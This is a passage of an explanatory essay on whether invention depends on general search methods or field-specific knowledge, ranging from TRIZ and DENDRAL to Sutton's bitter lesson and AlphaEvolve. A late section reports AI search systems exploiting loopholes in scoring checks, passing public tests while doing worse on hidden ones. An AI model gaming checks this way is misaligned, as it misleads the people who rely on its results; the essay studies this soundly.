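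5. Concentrate on the parts that fall short.
6. Use theory to extend the results to cases nobody has tested.

The argument that these methods apply outside aviation is mostly arithmetic. If a machine has three parts and there are 50 possible designs for each, there are 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible machines but only 150 parts to test. This is true of any such machine, not just aircraft, but testing the parts separately works only if they don't affect each other much. The best wing on its own, for example, may not be the best wing behind a particular propeller.

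Separate tests also show the inventor what went wrong. The Wrights suspected that their early gliders produced too little lift, so they weighed one down with chain and flew it as a kite. The wind kept changing the glider's angle, and they couldn't measure lift reliably until they tested small wings in a wind tunnel. The Wrights' numerical targets also mattered. Their 1901 glider flew nearly as well as any craft before it, which might have delighted a builder who was only trying to beat the last machine. The Wrights were discouraged because it missed their target, so they built the tunnel.

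Bradshaw applies the same reasoning to a model rocket that West Virginia high school students built in the late 1950s, and to research on AI. He imagines a researcher who adds a new component to a learning program, adjusts the program until it beats a rival by 2 per cent on one set of data, and credits the component. Like the builders who crashed one aeroplane after another, the researcher has tested only the whole program and can't tell which part made the difference. The advice makes sense for both aeroplanes and software, which is some evidence that it is general. But the last of the six principles helps only where there is already a theory to use.

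### TRIZ

The most ambitious attempt to write down rules of invention was TRIZ, a Russian acronym for "theory of inventive problem solving". Genrich Altshuller started work on it in the Soviet Union in 1946, when his job in the navy's Caspian flotilla was to evaluate proposals for inventions. In 1950 the authorities arrested him, partly because he and a friend had written to Stalin criticising government policy, and sentenced him to 25 years in a labour camp. They released him after Stalin's death, and he published the first paper on the theory in 1956.

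Altshuller and his colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of inventions, largely through patents. They concluded that the same problems recur in different industries and have the same kinds of solution. They thought that hard problems usually contain a technical contradiction, where improving one feature of a product makes another worse, as when making a part lighter also makes it weaker. Altshuller thought that the best inventions removed the contradiction, whereas an ordinary engineer would settle for a compromise.

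He condensed the solutions into 40 inventive principles, such as dividing an object into segments, doing part of the work in advance, or using composite materials. To help people choose among them, he made a table called the contradiction matrix. Its rows list 39 features an engineer might want to improve, and its columns list the same features as things that might get worse as a result. Most cells list up to four principles that had often resolved that conflict.

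A standard teaching example is the drinks can. A manufacturer wants thinner walls to save metal, but the cans at the bottom of a stack have to support the ones above.

1. The engineer describes the ideal result, which is a can that bears the load with almost no wall at all.
2. She states the contradiction in the terms of the matrix. She wants to improve a length, the thickness of the wall, and the feature that gets worse is the stress in the metal.
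3. She looks up the cell for that pair. It suggests segmentation, curvature, and a change in the material's properties.
4. She turns each suggestion into a design. Segmentation might mean a rippled wall, which is stiffer than a smooth one. Curvature might mean a rounded join between the wall and the lid instead of a sharp corner. A change of properties might mean a stronger alloy.

All three ideas are sensible, but they are easier to see for someone who already knows what a modern can looks like, and the knowledge that ripples stiffen a sheet of metal did not come from the matrix. The results also depend on how the engineer describes the problem. If she had described it as a conflict between weight and strength, the matrix would have given her four principles that are not on the first list, including removing a part of the object and making it cheap and disposable.

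Although Altshuller worked independently of Simon, his matrix provides the list of which operations remove which differences that users of means-ends analysis must otherwise supply themselves. The list is meant to cover all of engineering. If it is accurate, it would make a weak method much stronger without tying it to one industry. Patents alone aren't enough to establish its accuracy, which would take experiments comparing engineers who use TRIZ with engineers who don't.

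### What a surprise requires

Simon accepted that general rules need knowledge to work on. He wrote, "No surprise without expectations, and no expectations without knowledge." His favourite illustration from his own career was a study he began in 1935 of how the city of Milwaukee divided its playground money between maintenance and staff. He had learned from economics that officials should divide it so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. They didn't. Someone who had never studied economics would have seen an ordinary budget dispute, but Simon was surprised, and he spent the next fifty years studying how people make decisions when they can't work out the best one.

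Knowledge can also replace most of the search. Around 1760, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black found the law that predicts the final temperature when two substances mix. The data he used had been available for 25 to 35 years, but other scientists had failed to make sense of them. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) explains that the program BACON can find the law by varying one factor at a time. But if BACON also assumes that heat is conserved, hardly any search remains. The form of the law follows from the assumption, and the data are needed only to measure how much heat each substance holds.

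Bradshaw and colleagues say this makes it hard to understand why able scientists had so much trouble. Perhaps the scientists lacked the assumption, or a clear enough version of it. Black blamed his predecessors for confusing the quantity of heat in a body with its intensity, which is what a thermometer measures. If that was the obstacle, a better idea of heat would have helped them more than a better search procedure.

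Simon's advice to young scientists is consistent with this. He told them to learn a great deal, and to work on a problem only if they had a "secret weapon" that would let them solve it first, such as a new research tool, a surprising phenomenon that others had missed, or a background unlike that of most people in the field. He compared science to gambling and claimed only that his advice would improve their chances.

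## The view that invention rests on knowledge of each field

Edward Feigenbaum, who took his doctorate under Simon, also thought of discovery as a search through a problem space. But while working at Stanford University on DENDRAL, a program that identified molecules, he came to believe that the search procedure matters much less than what the searcher knows about the field.

In 1965 Feigenbaum wanted a scientific task for studying how people get from data to hypotheses, instead of the puzzles and games that Newell and Simon used. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested one from chemistry. Lederberg was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds there that no catalogue on Earth listed.

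### How DENDRAL identified a molecule

A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a substance, breaks its molecules into charged fragments, and sorts them by mass. The chemist then has to work out which molecule would break up in that way. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) explain that the core of the DENDRAL program was Lederberg's procedure for listing, without repeats, every arrangement of a given set of atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow. This list is the problem space, and it grows very quickly with the number of atoms. If we ignore three-dimensional shape, ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogens can form 75 different molecules, while 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319.

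DENDRAL used chemical knowledge to shorten the list of possible structures for a molecule. Suppose an unknown molecule has eight carbons, 16 hydrogens and one oxygen, so its mass is 128 units. Hundreds of arrangements fit that formula. Its mass spectrum has strong peaks at 57 and 99.

1. The two peaks add up to 156, which is 28 more than the whole molecule. A carbon atom and an oxygen atom together have a mass of 12 + 16 = 28, and a bonded pair of them seldom comes apart in the spectrometer. So both fragments probably contain the same pair, which stayed with one side of the molecule in some breaks and with the other side in others.
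2. The molecule is therefore probably a ketone, which has a carbon-oxygen pair in the middle and a chain of carbons on each side. Only 33 ketones have this formula.
3. Without the pair, the fragments have masses of 29 and 71. These are the masses of chains with two and five carbons, and only 8 of the 33 ketones have chains of those sizes.

The program then predicts a spectrum for each remaining molecule and compares it with the real one. These steps require no math harder than addition and subtraction, but they do require knowledge of how ketones break apart.

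The first version of DENDRAL contained much less chemical knowledge than later ones. When the team demonstrated it to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry, he saw how stupid it was. The team asked him what knowledge the program lacked, and a chemist from his laboratory worked with Bruce Buchanan almost daily to add it. The program improved while its core stayed the same, which is good evidence that the added chemistry caused the improvement. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, credited much of DENDRAL's power to the chemical knowledge it used to control the search and judge the candidates.

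### The knowledge principle

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, turned this experience into a general rule: "Our agents must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor." He and his colleagues had argued in a report on DENDRAL that general problem-solvers are too weak to perform well, and that this is true of people too. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert at algebra or at reading mass spectra. If so, even the most able people transfer little of their expertise between fields.

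This was an unusual opinion at the time. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1967 people said DENDRAL sounded like good chemistry and asked what it had to do with artificial intelligence. Ten years later, other researchers in the field were describing a shift from searching for a few powerful techniques to working out how to store and use large amounts of knowledge.

Another of his examples was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its builders started with MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, and removed its rules about infections but kept the part that reasoned from the rules. They spent less than 50 hours with a lung specialist and used 100 past cases to write 55 new rules. On 150 other cases, PUFF agreed with the expert about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the type of disease and how closely the severity ratings had to match.

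PUFF comes close to a controlled experiment, because the two programs reasoned in the same way and neither could diagnose anything until someone supplied rules about the relevant part of the body. But PUFF chose from a list of known diseases, so it is weak evidence about discovery. DENDRAL's task was closer to discovery, since the answer could be a molecule that nobody had described, but it still had to follow the known rules of bonding. Lindsay and colleagues admit that this single notation for hypotheses limits where the methods apply. They also say that DENDRAL's success, at a time when general systems were failing, does not settle which approach is better.

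Feigenbaum thought textbooks don't make people experts because much of an expert's knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice. The expert can't state this knowledge because "he knows more than he is aware of knowing". He thought this was why scientists and doctors train by working under a master. An outsider could draw the knowledge out by going through many specific cases with the expert, as PUFF's builders did. None of PUFF's 55 rules was in any medical textbook.

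Extracting knowledge by hand has to be done again for each field. The DENDRAL team hoped to avoid this by automating the extraction, and the rule-finding program Meta-DENDRAL was their attempt. This weakens the case against general methods, because although DENDRAL needed chemical knowledge to identify a molecule, a general procedure might be able to acquire the knowledge needed in each field.

### Many small improvements

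Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI for nine years, makes a similar case about innovation as a whole. He thinks that most progress comes from many small improvements, and that a single deep idea rarely accounts for much of it. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he relies partly on economists' research on innovation and partly on citation counts, which show no academic field advancing in large jumps. But citations are a poor measure of the biggest ideas, because researchers stop citing what everyone uses; for instance, few engineers who use calculus cite Newton.

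One of Hanson's cases is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, including better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of Hanson's exchanges with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson points out that these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped them much. He argues that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

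Hanson himself supplies another possible explanation for Engelbart's failure. He thinks that good software ideas mostly have to wait until computers are cheap enough to run them (*Our Future*, a collection of his posts). In 1968 a computer cost far more than the person using it, so Engelbart may have lacked hardware rather than insights.

Hanson also compares minds with cities. Land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised the city. Anyone with a powerful theory of cities could build a better city on cheap land and sell it for trillions of dollars. Nobody expects this, because "what makes cities work well is mostly getting lots of details right", and he thinks the same is true of minds.

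Details could matter more than insight because small improvements compound. A thousand improvements of 0.1 per cent each would make a tool about 2.7 times as good, while a single insight that improved it by 10 per cent would be worth only about 95 of them. A large community making small improvements would therefore soon overtake a small team that had the insight.

This is a strong argument against expecting one idea to replace detailed work, but a much weaker one against a general method that does the detailed work. If a machine could find each of the thousand improvements in half the time, progress would be twice as fast, though no single step would look like a breakthrough. Hanson would say that the improvements are too different from one another for one method to find them all. He notes that much innovation in software consists of making a new component that is similar to an old one but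 works in a slightly different setting. Programmers try to write components that work everywhere, but usually find it hard.

### Does the overall design matter?

Hanson applies the same reasoning to AI. In a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he says that architecture, the overall design of a system, made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research, and that in brains, cities and economies it matters less than "a mass of capable detail". Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that Hanson makes strong assertions in the passage on the basis of weaker citations.

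The claim about architecture has held up poorly. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design now used for language, images and the structure of proteins. This one design has spread across many fields with fairly little rebuilding, which one would not expect from Hanson's account. He could correctly reply that the gains since then also owe a lot to faster chips, more data and thousands of small refinements.

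Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program Eurisko, came to the same opinion as Hanson from experience. He concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew too little, so he started a project called Cyc, whose staff wrote out common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's entries were not knowledge at all. He wrote that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but the chimpanzee would not know what they meant. Lenat seems to have been half right, since language models do need a vast amount of knowledge, but they learn it from text rather than from rules written by people.

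### A theory of betterness

Hanson makes his most general argument in *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 blog post about the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself more intelligent. He takes intelligence to mean the ability to do mental tasks well, averaged over many tasks. Each task draws on many separate skills, so no single change would improve them all. A general theory of intelligence would then be much the same as a general theory of how to be better at things.

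Hanson sees little reason to expect "a useful grand unified theory of betterness". People call a cup of tea, a car and a proof "better" because of what they want from each. He argues that betterness is mostly a concept about us, so it need not match "something out there about which we can make powerful discoveries". In a later post, reproduced in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he still doubted that betterness has a "lumpy conceptual essence".

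Critics answered that the comparison is unfair because better tea and better cars have little in common except that people prefer them, whereas good reasoning about tea and about cars might depend on the same mechanism. There is some evidence for a shared mechanism. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* reports that verbal and mathematical ability have a correlation of 0.72, almost as high as the 0.76 between the strength of a person's two hands. It argues that if "strength" is a useful concept, so is "intelligence".

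Correlations between test scores don't show which side is right, because Hanson's account also predicts them. Suppose that verbal and mathematical tests each draw equally on 100 mental skills and share 72 of them, and that people's levels in different skills are unrelated. The correlation between the tests would be 72/100 = 0.72, even though no single mechanism produces it. Finding out whether one change to a mind, or to a program, can improve many unrelated abilities at once would be more informative.

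### The no-free-lunch theorem

There is also a mathematical argument that general methods are weak. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about searching a finite set of candidates for good scores. The theorem compares methods that never check the same candidate twice. If we average over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, all such methods do equally well, by any measure that depends only on the scores they find. In symbols, the sum

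Σ P(d | f, m, a), taken over all f,

is the same for every method a. Here f is one way of assigning the scores, m is the number of checks so far, and d is the list of scores found.

As a small example, suppose there are three points, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible problems. The table gives the number of checks needed to find a 1.

| Scores of A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A | Order B, A, C |
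|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column has four 1s, two 2s, one 3 and one "never". The three remaining orders give the same totals. An order's good results on one problem are offset by worse results on another.

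A method that used earlier scores to choose its next point would do no better. Suppose A scores 0. Four problems are still possible, and B and C each score 1 in two of them. Whatever the searcher has seen, each unchecked point scores 1 in exactly half of the remaining problems, so the earlier scores don't help in choosing where to look next.

If no method is better than any other on average, a method that does well in chemistry must do so because it suits chemistry in some way. This gives some support to the view that invention depends on field-specific knowledge. DENDRAL's rule about ketones, for example, would be useless for molecules that broke at random.

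### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and almost all of them have no pattern. If each of our baker's 400 combinations of time and temperature could make either a good loaf or a bad one, there would be 2⁴⁰⁰ possible problems, a number with 121 digits. In nearly all of them, good and bad loaves are scattered at random, so the result at 33 °C doesn't help predict the result at 36 °C. Hill climbing works on real dough because similar times and temperatures tend to give similar loaves.

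Even slight knowledge of the pattern can make one search order better than another. Suppose A, B and C are oven temperatures in rising order, and we know that if one of them works, every hotter one does too. Only four of the eight problems fit this: 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. Checking C first finds a 1 in one check whenever there is one, while starting at A and working upwards takes two checks on average.

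But the knowledge helps only if it gives some indication of where to look. If we know only that exactly one temperature works, three problems remain possible, and checking the temperatures in any order takes two checks on average.

The theorem shows that a method has to assume something about its problems, but leaves open how widely the same assumption holds. If small changes usually have small effects in chemistry, baking and aircraft design alike, a method that assumes this is as general as a researcher needs. People who think invention rests on knowledge of each field can still say that what all fields share is too little to make a strong method. In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson writes that some of our best theories are very general but most are specific to a context. This is a claim about the world, and no theorem about all possible problems can prove or refute it.

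Simplicity may be one shared pattern. A reader of Hanson's 2011 post argued that much of being better at things is being better at inductive inference, or predicting new cases from old ones. Inductive inference already has a general theory, universal induction, which gives more weight to simpler explanations of the data. So a theory of at least a large part of being better at things exists, and there may be more to discover.

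The same reader conceded that the theory doesn't immediately tell anyone how to build a machine that uses it. People who side with Hanson think this concession defeats the reader's argument. To apply the theory exactly, a computer would have to consider every possible program that could have produced the data, which no computer can finish doing. Hanson had already allowed for this in his replies, writing that "theories of betterness can exist, but are unlikely to add great power."

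Another reader compared the real question to whether a general, practical method of compressing files exists, and thought the answer was plainly yes. Compression has its own version of the no-free-lunch theorem. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still recover them. General compression programs work anyway because the files people want to store are full of repetition.

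Compression also gives some support to Hanson's view. The general program zip shrinks text well but hardly shrinks recorded music. FLAC, a format designed for sound, typically makes a recording 30 to 50 per cent smaller without losing any data. Its designers knew that each moment of a sound wave is easy to predict from the moments just before it, though a program trained on enough recordings might learn this too.

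## The view that learning and search at scale are the general method

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all new knowledge comes from one process, called blind variation and selective retention. People and animals try things without being able to tell which will work, and they keep what does. Blind trials need not be random. A rat that tries the arms of a maze from left to right is searching blindly if the order is unrelated to where the food is. Campbell accepted that experts take shortcuts, but he thought people had learned those shortcuts through earlier blind trials.

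Gabora (2013) objects that creative people don't work like this. Each sketch Picasso made for *Guernica* changed the standard by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed on equal terms the way members of a generation do. This is a good objection to the theory as an account of human psychology, but a weaker one to a machine built on it, because the machine's makers can hold the standard fixed.

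Blindness also comes in degrees. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes an idea partly by how much its creator knew beforehand about whether it would be useful. A program that has learned from millions of chemistry papers will guess less blindly than a beginner, but it still has to test its guesses.

### Universal induction and universal search

Ray Solomonoff, who devised universal induction, worked out what a completely general method would look like. He wanted a theory of inductive reasoning that would cover every subject, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the data, and gave a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

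Suppose we have seen the digits 01 repeated fifty times. A 20-bit program prints 01 for ever, and a 30-bit program prints 01 fifty times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the first is 10 bits shorter, so it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only candidates, the chance that the next digit is 0 would be 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 per cent. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* explains that every computable hypothesis gets some weight, so the method excludes none in advance. This is also why no computer can finish the calculation.

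In 1973 Leonid Levin, then in the Soviet Union, published a search that a computer can run, provided that it can check answers quickly. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, set out the procedure. It runs programs in phases, and in phase k each program of n bits gets 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ steps:

| Phase | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
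| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. In phase 20 it gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, which is enough. Because no program in Levin's scheme is the beginning of another, phase k takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total. The whole search therefore takes at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ steps, about 2.1 million, or 2,100 times as many as the 10-bit program alone.

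In general, Levin's search takes roughly 2ⁿ times as long as the best program of n bits. This factor stays the same however hard the particular case is, so in one sense no method is better. But if a 50-bit program, about the length of six typed characters, could solve a problem in one second, Levin's search might need 2⁵⁰ seconds, or about 36 million years.

Neither method contradicts the no-free-lunch theorem, because both favour answers that come from short programs.

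### Knowledge as a shorter description

Levin's search becomes practical when the programs likely to work have short codes. Schaul and Schmidhuber tried this on a set of logic puzzles by giving the shortest codes to two existing solvers. By design, their search never took more than three times as long as the better solver. But their language could express only runs of those two solvers, so the search was less general. They call this trade-off between generality and speed unresolvable, since a more general language always means a bigger slowdown.

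Schaul and Schmidhuber chose the codes by hand, but a system could also learn them. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) develop Solomonoff's 1985 suggestion that experience with old problems can shorten the description of solutions to new ones, for instance by letting the solver reuse parts. They prove that the largest possible speed-up doubles with each bit of information the training data share with the solution. If experience shortened the 50-bit program's description to 20 bits, the search would take about twelve days instead of 36 million years.

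On this view, the general method is a search that works in every field, and knowledge of a particular field makes the search fast there. The practical question is whether one process can acquire the knowledge for every field.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks learning and search can serve as the general method, given enough computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he claims that AI researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but that simpler methods using more computation then did better. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of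 words and the human vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks replaced hand-written descriptions of edges and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. The available computation hardly changes during a single project, so adding knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a decade or two it grows enormously, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake those that can't. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

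Sutton and Robin Hanson both think that what minds contain is endlessly detailed. Hanson infers that no powerful general theory can replace the details, while Sutton infers that people should stop writing the details in and should build "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Sutton's view is compatible with Feigenbaum's claim that programs must be rich in knowledge, because he objects only to people supplying that knowledge by hand.

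Sutton's examples come from fields that suit learning and search at scale. A Go program can play itself millions of times because the rules determine who won, and speech and vision researchers could collect huge numbers of examples. Few sciences have either advantage. Sutton also concedes that modern vision networks still build in a few human ideas, such as convolution, which treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture. The essay is good evidence about how to build game players and speech recognisers, but extending it to chemistry takes a further argument.

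### How a language model learns from checks

Language models are the main attempt to extend it. Their developers use learning twice before any search for a discovery begins.

1. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on text from every field they can collect. The network predicts the next piece of each text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next piece more likely. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper is easier for a network that has picked up some chemistry, so it acquires this without anyone writing rules about ketones.
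2. They then train the model on tasks with an automatic check, such as programming problems with tests or mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes many attempts at each task, a program scores them, and the procedure makes the successful attempts more likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. The simplest version of the method pushes the model toward or away from each attempt in proportion to the attempt's score minus the average. The push is +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure, so the eight pushes add up to zero. Over very many problems, the model becomes more likely to do whatever tends to precede a pass, such as trying a simpler case or checking a calculation.

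This is close to Campbell's process, except that training retains a change in the model's habits instead of a single idea. The changed habits may help the model solve new problems, but a high score does not guarantee this. Achille and Soatto warn that a model with unlimited computing power could pass every check by brute force without learning any strategy that transfers.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, adds a search on top of the trained model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

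1. The user writes a program that scores solutions, and supplies a starting solution in the form of code. The starting code can be very crude.
2. The system picks a program from its database and adds some other good ones for inspiration, along with their scores.
3. A language model reads all this and proposes changes to the code. A fast model makes many proposals, and a slower, stronger one makes occasional better ones.
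4. The system runs each new program and scores it. The user can put easy tests first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, so the search is less likely to get stuck the way our baker did at 21 °C.

Often the program being evolved is a search procedure. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that asking a language model for a new idea takes more time and computation than testing a candidate. If the idea is a new way of searching, one request can lead to millions of tests.

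The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimisation program and changed it until the program found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The reduction compounds for large matrices, because a matrix can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block can be split again in the same way. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes five rounds of splitting, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

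Google DeepMind had earlier built AlphaTensor specifically to find ways of multiplying matrices, and for the 4 × 4 case it had improved on Strassen's algorithm only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve is a more general system, but it also used newer and much larger models, so comparing the two doesn't show how much generality helped.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It also made an important part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

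These gains depended on more than the language model. When the team gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of letting it build on earlier successes, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. Leaving out background information about the problem also made the results worse.

### What later systems added

Researchers have since applied the same loop in other fields. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut a DNA-sequencing program's errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. On a problem in running electricity grids, it raised the share of cases where a neural network finds a workable solution from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. The method does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

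TTT-Discover, a successor from January 2026, continues to train the model on the problem it is working on. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that it improved a piece of code from the protein-structure program AlphaFold by more than 15 per cent over the best human version. The engineers who set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best human experts, "but executed better". Cunningham and Shetty nevertheless expect the gains from any one generation of models to run out quickly.

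It is hard to tell how much of such gains to credit to the search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. People made about 60 per cent of that improvement before they used AlphaEvolve, by reformulating the calculation and designing a better way to solve it. AlphaEvolve then refined their program and added the rest. It might have found some of the earlier gains if it had gone first, but the whole calculation rests on a technique that mathematicians have developed over 40 years.

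In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems that work like AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of change was adjusting numerical settings, and about 30 per cent of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The team also took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their settings, using the same type of statistical optimiser that developed the chocolate chip cookies. With 24 tests each, 13 of the 15 matched or beat the best program from the full run.

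Much of the late search in these runs was therefore ordinary tuning, which older general tools do more efficiently. But the tuner still needed a good program to work on, and a language model had written it. The runs were short, at 100 rounds each, and may not be typical of AlphaEvolve.

### Is only the loop general?

AlphaEvolve's loop of proposing candidates, scoring them and keeping the better ones is little more than hill climbing, which is general but weak. A critic in Feigenbaum's tradition can therefore argue that only the loop is general, and that AlphaEvolve's strength comes from knowledge of each field, some of it in the model and some in the user's head.

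There is good evidence that the user contributes to the results. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment they looked for small Nikodym sets, which are a kind of set of points in a q × q grid. The smallest known ones leave out roughly q√q points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only about q log q, which is roughly a tenth as many when q is near 10,000. The mathematicians then told AlphaEvolve that leaving out q√q points was possible, without explaining how, and it found such sets.

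Reports of how much work AlphaEvolve's users do seem to conflict. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Both can be true if a first attempt is quick but the expert then has to keep correcting how the problem is stated.

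DENDRAL's builders had to add its chemistry by hand, and none of that work would have carried over to medicine. A language model gets its knowledge of chemistry, medicine and programming from one training procedure, which nobody has to rebuild for each field. If the general method includes this training as well as the loop, then the critic is right that the knowledge is field-specific but wrong to conclude that the method of getting it must be too.

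According to a theorem by Achille and Soatto, training data speed up a search only to the extent that they share information with the solution. Feigenbaum thought that much of what experts know never reaches a textbook, and a model can't learn from text that nobody wrote. Go programs avoided this problem by generating their own experience through self-play, but self-play works because the rules determine who won.

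Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. They were judging one system in 2025, and the proofs that other AI systems produced in 2026 make it much less safe to assume that learning and search in general have the same limit.

### The dependence on an automatic check

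Every stage after the reading of text needs a way to tell which attempts are better. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve therefore cannot handle tasks that require manual experiments. The gains in genomics and electricity grids fit the same pattern, because both came from improving software whose output a computer could score.

A search needs a way to measure progress as well as a way to check the final answer. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of arranging cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting the cylinders that touch gives almost no guidance, because two that nearly touch score no better than two that are far apart. A score based on the distances between them gave better results faster. Somebody has to understand the problem well enough to think of such a score.

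A search can also exploit flaws in the check. If a function must be positive everywhere but the scoring program tests it only at certain points, the search may produce a function that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues met several loopholes of this kind. Pelleriti and colleagues found a related problem in programming contests, where two of the four systems did well on the public tests but worse on hidden ones in at least 30 per cent of the rescored problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

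Where no direct check exists, users can sometimes build a substitute. Google scored its job-assignment rules on a simulator of its data centres, tested the best rule on workloads not used in the search, and found the same gain after putting it into use. A simulator this good already contains most of what its makers know about the system. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to judge qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, but Georgiev and colleagues found that unreliable answers from cheap models created loopholes.

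When a check exists but is slow, it can limit how much a system searches. The AlphaEvolve paper describes spending about 100 hours of computing on each candidate as feasible, because many machines can share the work. But a drug trial or a crop experiment may take months however many machines are available, which allows perhaps a few dozen candidates. A system limited to so few trials has to rely mostly on what its model learned beforehand, because it cannot run the millions of trials that helped in Go.

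## Whether written rules of invention work in more than one field

A researcher who can run only a few dozen trials needs good advice about which ones to choose. Polya, Altshuller and Simon all wrote such advice and expected it to help in many fields. Testing this means applying the written rules in one field, seeing whether useful results follow, and then trying the same rules in another. Douglas Lenat did this with two programs, AM and Eurisko, in the 1970s and early 1980s.

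### AM's rediscovery of arithmetic

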